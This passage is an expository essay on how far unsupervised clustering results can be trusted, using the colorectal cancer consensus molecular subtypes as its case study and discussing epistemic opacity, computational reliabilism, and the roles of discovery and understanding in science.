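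A proof checker could verify many facts about a clustering. Someone could prove formally that pairing the four fish by length gives the smallest sum of squared distances when length is measured in feet, and that pairing them by weight does so when length is measured in yards. Lean would accept both proofs, since both statements are true. For a sparse autoencoder, someone could prove how closely a dictionary rebuilds a network's activity on a given text. But nobody knows how to state formally that a grouping is correct, or that a dictionary contains the features the network really uses.

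Mathematicians can see that the version with p = 0 is not the twin prime conjecture because they had agreed on what the conjecture meant long before anyone wrote it in Lean. Two analysts who divide the same patients into groups have no such agreement about what they are looking for. They could agree, for instance, that the best grouping is the one with the lowest k-means sum for a particular table in particular units. A checker could then determine whether a grouping met that standard, but a colleague who preferred other units would have no reason to accept the result.

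## Relying on results that nobody fully understands

Nobody knows how to state the claim that tumours come in a certain number of kinds in a form that a proof checker could verify. Doctors therefore have to decide without a proof whether a grouping is good enough to act on. Specialists in colorectal cancer faced this problem in the early 2010s, when six research teams had each divided the disease into subtypes and their lists did not match.

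### Six classifications and four subtypes

All six teams had clustered tumours by the activity of their genes, but with different tumours and methods. One team found three subtypes in 90 tumours, using consensus clustering and the gap statistic. Another found five in 1,113. The six teams found 27 subtypes in total. Every team had one subtype rich in tumours with microsatellite instability, a sign that cells have lost the ability to repair certain errors in their DNA, and another in which genes typical of connective tissue were unusually active. Apart from the tumours with faulty repair, the classifications largely differed, according to *Prognostic Cancer Gene Expression Signatures*, a 2021 review.

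Guinney, Dienstmann and colleagues (2015), in *The Consensus Molecular Subtypes of Colorectal Cancer*, describe how the teams resolved this:

1. They pooled 18 collections of gene measurements, from 4,151 patients, and prepared all of them in the same way.
2. Each team applied its own classification to every collection, so that each tumour received six labels. A seventh team compared the results, and only this team could see the clinical records in the shared store.
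3. For every two subtypes $A$ and $B$, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tumours in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

4. They treated the 27 subtypes as points in a network, linked them by similarity, and ran a clustering program on the network. It returned four clusters, which became the consensus subtypes.
5. They assigned a tumour to a consensus subtype if more of its six labels came from that cluster than chance would easily explain.

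If one team's subtype has 400 tumours, another's has 500, and 300 tumours are in both, the similarity is 300/600, or 0.5. For the last step, suppose a cluster contains seven of the 27 labels. Someone who drew six labels at random would get at least three of those seven about 16 per cent of the time, and at least four about 2 per cent. The consortium set its limit at 5 per cent, so a tumour would need at least four of its six labels to be in the cluster.

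Of the 3,962 tumours in this comparison, 3,104 (78 per cent) met the condition and 858 did not. The consortium then trained a classifier on the 3,104 so that other researchers could assign new tumours to subtypes from their gene measurements alone. The classifier placed 339 of the 858 in a subtype, leaving 519 (13 per cent of the total) unassigned.

### What the consortium found and what it decided

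The teams had worked separately, so nobody could have arranged for their six classifications to overlap as much as they did. Most tumours got labels that corresponded. A smaller study from 2017, *Prognosis of stage III colorectal carcinomas with FOLFOX adjuvant chemotherapy*, gives some further support. It clustered 101 tumours into four groups of its own and then ran the consortium's classifier on them. The classifier assigned 80 of the tumours to a subtype, and 63 of those were in the corresponding group. The match was nearly perfect for two of the subtypes, but the study's figures imply that only 10 of the 19 tumours in the connective-tissue subtype matched.

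The number of clusters, four, depended more on a decision by the consortium. The clustering program has a setting for how finely it divides the network, and the consortium tried values from 1.6 to 10. The lowest gave three clusters, the highest gave five, and 3.8 gave four. The consortium chose 3.8 because it scored best on cluster separation, which is a sensible rule but not the only one. In 2022 *Gene interaction perturbation network deciphers a high-resolution taxonomy in colorectal cancer* clustered 2,167 tumours by how pairs of genes behave together, instead of by single genes, and reported six subtypes.

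The share of tumours that fit no subtype also depends on the consortium's cutoff. The classifier gives each tumour a probability for each subtype, and the consortium required at least 0.5, so a lower cutoff would have left fewer tumours unclassified. The consortium found that the unclassified tumours lie mostly between the four subtypes and do not form a fifth. Guinney and colleagues suggest that these tumours may be in transition, or may contain more than one kind of tissue. The same pattern would also appear if colorectal cancer varied continuously and the four subtypes were the regions where tumours are most concentrated.

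Guinney and colleagues also chose to prepare all the data in one way, a choice similar to the one between feet and yards. This made the six classifications comparable, but they acknowledge that it prevented them from testing how much the preparation itself affects the subtypes.

Guinney and colleagues used the consensus labels as their "gold standard" and tested the classifier only on tumours about which the six classifications already agreed. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduces the consensus on the clearer cases. That accuracy was above 90 per cent for every subtype, including in a test on a type of gene measurement that they had left out of training. But when they trained the classifier on frozen tissue and tested it on tissue preserved in wax, it missed 30 per cent of the tumours of the metabolic subtype.

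### How the subtypes have fared

None of the clustering used survival times, so they can serve as a partial check on the subtypes. In the consortium's data, patients with the fourth subtype, CMS4, relapsed and died sooner, even after allowing for cancer stage and several known mutations. Patients with CMS1 did very badly after relapsing.

Later research broadly agrees. *An immunohistochemistry-based classification of colorectal cancer resembling the consensus molecular subtypes* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which patients with CMS4 had the worst survival if their cancer had not spread to distant organs, and patients with CMS1 had the worst survival if it had. The last column of the table shows survival in FIRE-3, a trial in patients whose cancer had spread, as reported in the 2025 review *Prognostic and predictive molecular biomarkers in colorectal cancer*.

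| Subtype | Main features | Share of tumours (2015) | Survival in FIRE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS1, immune | faulty DNA repair, many mutations, many immune cells | 14% | 15.9 months |
| CMS2, canonical | strong activity in two well-known growth pathways | 37% | 29.0 months |
| CMS3, metabolic | altered metabolism | 13% | 18.6 months |
| CMS4, mesenchymal | connective tissue, invasion, new blood vessels | 23% | 24.8 months |
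| None | mixtures of the above | 13% | not reported |

Subtypes that predict survival help in choosing between two drugs only if the difference in how well the drugs work varies by subtype. FIRE-3 compared bevacizumab, which hinders the growth of blood vessels, with cetuximab, which blocks a receptor that tumours use to grow. Another trial of these drugs, CALGB/SWOG 80405, found that bevacizumab worked better for CMS1 and cetuximab worked better for CMS2.

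The review's explanation, however, weakens the case for using the subtypes to choose a drug. CMS1 tumours often have mutations that make drugs like cetuximab ineffective, and CMS2 tumours are more often on the left side of the bowel, where such drugs work better. Doctors can already test for the mutations and see which side the tumour is on. If those two facts account for the whole difference, knowing the subtype adds nothing to the choice.

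The proportions of the groups also change when the cancer spreads. *Integrated molecular subtyping defines a curable oligometastatic state in colorectal liver metastasis* (2018) applied the classification to liver metastases from 93 patients. It found CMS2 in 62 per cent, CMS4 in 12 per cent, CMS1 in 1 per cent and CMS3 in none. A review from August 2026, *Integrative Profiling of Tumor and Blood Microenvironments*, reports that the use of the subtypes in metastatic disease is still debated, partly because different tumours in one patient can get different subtypes.

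Treatment still depends mainly on the stage of the cancer, microsatellite instability and a few mutations. In October 2026, *The Optimal Biological Therapy for Conversion in Patients with RAS-Wild-Type Colorectal Cancer* still described choosing drugs by subtype as something that could improve results in future. Eleven years on, the subtypes give researchers a shared way to classify tumours and predict survival fairly well, but they are not a standard basis for choosing treatment.

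### Epistemic opacity and computational reliabilism

Suppose a doctor receives a report that a patient's tumour is CMS2. The classifier consists of 500 decision trees with about 70 branching points each, or about 35,000 in all. She could follow any one tree, but she couldn't work through all 500 before the patient needs treatment. Even if she did, she wouldn't learn whether CMS2 is a sensible category.

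The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes epistemically opaque. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes a process as epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter to whether it justifies a claim. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) adds a time limit, so that a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision can't survey its steps soon enough to use what they learn. He stresses that opacity is relative to that person. The classifier may be opaque to the doctor and much less so to the statistician who built it.

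Many philosophers respond by asking for transparency, so that people can see how a process reached its output. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism as an alternative for computer simulations. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends it to machine learning. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. It must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough.

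This position has some appeal, because people already rely on their eyesight without knowing how the brain processes an image, and on the testimony of experts whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Schliesser accepts that relying on a language model is opaque in the same way as relying on a human expert. If people had to follow every step before believing a result, they could accept very little of science. Durán gives the example of the microscope, which scientists trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users are trained, and a community of researchers knows how to judge what those users report.

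Durán argues that people can recognise a reliable system by three kinds of indicators. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. The second is scientific practice, which covers the expertise of the people involved and how well the system fits with established knowledge. The third is social and consists of the debates in which other researchers replicate, criticise and accept or reject the results.

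Durán insists that technical performance is not enough, and he gives a good example. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of which showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network distinguished these photographs from the others with about 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network passed a kind of null test. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis" and denies that anyone could be justified in calling a person a criminal on the strength of the network's output, because its categories had no connection with what is known about crime.

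The colorectal subtypes do much better on these indicators. The classifier works on several kinds of gene measurement, cancer specialists helped to design it, the subtypes connect with known biology, and rival teams took part in the comparison. Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations were close to those of local doctors. The liver metastases suggest a similar limit, since a classification built from bowel tumours may not be reliable elsewhere in the body.

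### Measuring reliability without an answer key

People normally measure how often a system is right by comparing its outputs with known correct answers. An unsupervised result comes with no such answers, which is a difficulty for reliabilism.

Agreement between methods cannot fill the gap. Suppose that two classifications have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and that they disagree about a share $D$ of the tumours. Wherever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so

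$$e_1 + e_2 \ge D$$

In the 2017 study, the two classifications put 17 of the 80 classified tumours, or 21 per cent, in groups that did not match. If each of the 80 has one correct subtype among the four, at least one classification must be wrong about each of the 17, so their average error rate is at least 10.6 per cent. The amount of disagreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because two classifications could agree about every tumour and both be wrong. All six of the original teams measured gene activity, so anything that distorts such measurements could have misled them all.

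Researchers can also test a method on data where they know the answer and assume that it will do as well elsewhere. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe a case where this assumption failed badly. Physicists wanted a program that could detect new phenomena in collider data without specifying in advance what those phenomena would look like. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, on images of jets, which are sprays of particles. They expected it to reconstruct familiar jets well and unfamiliar ones badly, so that a bad reconstruction would indicate an anomaly.

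The method worked in simulations that used jets from top quarks to stand in for the unknown, even when up to 10 per cent of the training images were top-quark jets. Other physicists then swapped the roles, training a network on top-quark jets and using it to flag ordinary ones. It did worse than picking images at random. Top-quark jets have a more complex structure, and the network was bad at rebuilding complex images whether or not they were anomalous. The method's success in the original test had depended on the anomalies being more complex than the ordinary jets. Researchers who tried other ways of training and scoring found that the best choice depended on the anomaly, so they could not optimise the method without some idea of what they were looking for.

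Durán's reliabilist definition of justification doesn't help a doctor who has one report based on four subtypes and another based on six. Under this definition, a belief is justified if the process behind it is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone has measured this. The position is consistent and may be right about eyesight, but the doctor wants to know which report comes from a reliable system.

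Durán's indicators are meant to help with this, but people need some reason to think that an indicator is correlated with correctness. Microscope makers can check their instruments by looking at objects of known size. Nobody can check in the same way whether stable clusterings tend to be true, and k-means gives a stable clustering of points spread evenly along a line even though they form no real groups. Durán acknowledges that he has no full answer to how people should weigh the indicators or settle conflicts between them. Duede wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established an explanation of why networks are reliable that did not rest on their past success.

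I think the objection succeeds against some claims about the subtypes and fails against others.

The objection is strongest against the claim that colorectal cancer has four kinds, because no later observation is expected to reveal the right number. It is much weaker against the claim that patients with CMS4 relapse sooner after surgery. Researchers can check that claim on new patients and report an error rate, so reliabilism applies to it as it does to a supervised classifier.

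### Suggesting a hypothesis and justifying it

Researchers cluster tumours partly because the groups may lead them to questions nobody had thought to ask. If doctors only wanted to predict relapse, they could train a program on relapses directly, without subtypes. Duede argues that using an opaque model to find new questions raises no problem of justification. He uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. For example, a chemist may get an idea from a dream, as long as the experiment that tests it is sound.

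His clearest case concerns knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. They then identified the three measurements that mattered most to its predictions. From these they formed a conjecture, looked for counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved it. The proof doesn't mention the network, so the theorem doesn't depend on the network being reliable.

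In his other case, a network predicted where the aftershocks of an earthquake would occur, scoring 0.85 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. The scientists could then defend an improved theory on ordinary scientific grounds. Both networks learned from correct answers, but the argument applies equally to a clustering, since it doesn't matter where a hypothesis comes from.

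For the cancer subtypes, the hypothesis might be that bevacizumab helps CMS1 patients more than cetuximab does. Doctors can test this by randomly assigning CMS1 patients to one of the two drugs and comparing how long they live. The trial would justify the conclusion even if the six original classifications had been badly made or CMS1 were only a region in a continuum. Guinney and colleagues similarly offer the subtypes as a tool for reanalysing trials, and warn that even a classification based on relevant features may fail to predict who responds to a drug.

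The mathematicians studying knots no longer needed the network once they had their proof, but a doctor who wants to apply the result of the cancer trial still needs the classifier to identify patients with CMS1. The subtype doesn't have to be a natural kind, but the classifier does have to pick out the same sort of patient in her hospital as it did in the trial. Researchers can avoid this dependence if they discover what CMS1 patients have in common that makes the drug work, and test for that instead.

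### What is lost without understanding

Boge and de Regt hold that science aims at understanding as well as discovery. In their view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, which means roughly that they can see what the theory implies without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who knows that gas molecules move faster when heated can tell at once that the pressure in a sealed can will rise in a fire. A network that flags an odd collision doesn't give physicists this kind of understanding. It might even rely on features of the data for which they have no concepts, in which case they could not fit the discovery into any theory.

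In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart asks what a person would need in order to learn from a network's prediction why the predicted thing happens. The person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, such as one that names a cause, a mechanism or a law of nature. They must also have good reason to accept the explanation and be able to use it, for example to infer what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.

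Someone who trains a network and uses its predictions usually doesn't know whether the network contains an explanation at all. It may be tracking causes, or only correlations that happen to hold in its data. Beisbart discusses an apparent exception, a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets. He describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out", because the network's designers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

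Beisbart does not conclude that such models are useless for understanding. In one study he discusses, researchers ran a machine-learning model of the climate with and without the effect of human activity, and the model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that effect. The model did not explain global warming by itself, but it gave the researchers evidence about a cause. Beisbart also accepts Duede's point about discovery, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

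By Beisbart's standard, "because it is CMS4" is a poor answer to a patient who asks why her cancer came back, because it only places her tumour among others that often come back. An explanation would have to describe what those tumours do that makes them return. The consortium's description includes some possible causes, such as signals that help a tumour to invade nearby tissue. CMS1 is better explained. Its tumours mostly cannot repair certain errors in their DNA, so they accumulate mutations and produce abnormal proteins that the immune system can recognise more easily. This helps to explain why drugs that lift restraints on the immune system work well against tumours with microsatellite instability, which results from the repair defect. Doctors knew about the instability before the consortium met, and it is the part of the CMS1 description that they now use to choose treatments.

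People can use a result well without understanding it. A reliabilist can fairly point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Trials had shown that it relieved pain, and patients were right to take it.

But understanding also helps people judge where a result will stop being reliable, a question the indicators left open. Once the physicists knew that their anomaly detector responded to complexity, they could explain why it had failed and predict which other anomalies it would miss. Schliesser argues that investigators can usually reconstruct why an aeroplane crashed and change the design, but when an opaque model contributes to an accident, they may never learn which internal state was responsible.

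Recent studies indicate that the CMS4 subtype reflects the connective tissue around the cancer cells as well as the state of the cells themselves, according to *Multi Omics Integration in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from May 2026. That tissue includes cells that the tumour has activated and that help to keep immune cells out. The prediction that CMS4 patients do badly may be as accurate as before, but a drug aimed only at the cancer cells now looks less promising. Doctors also have reason to be careful with small samples, because two pieces of the same tumour may contain different amounts of this tissue and so get different subtypes.
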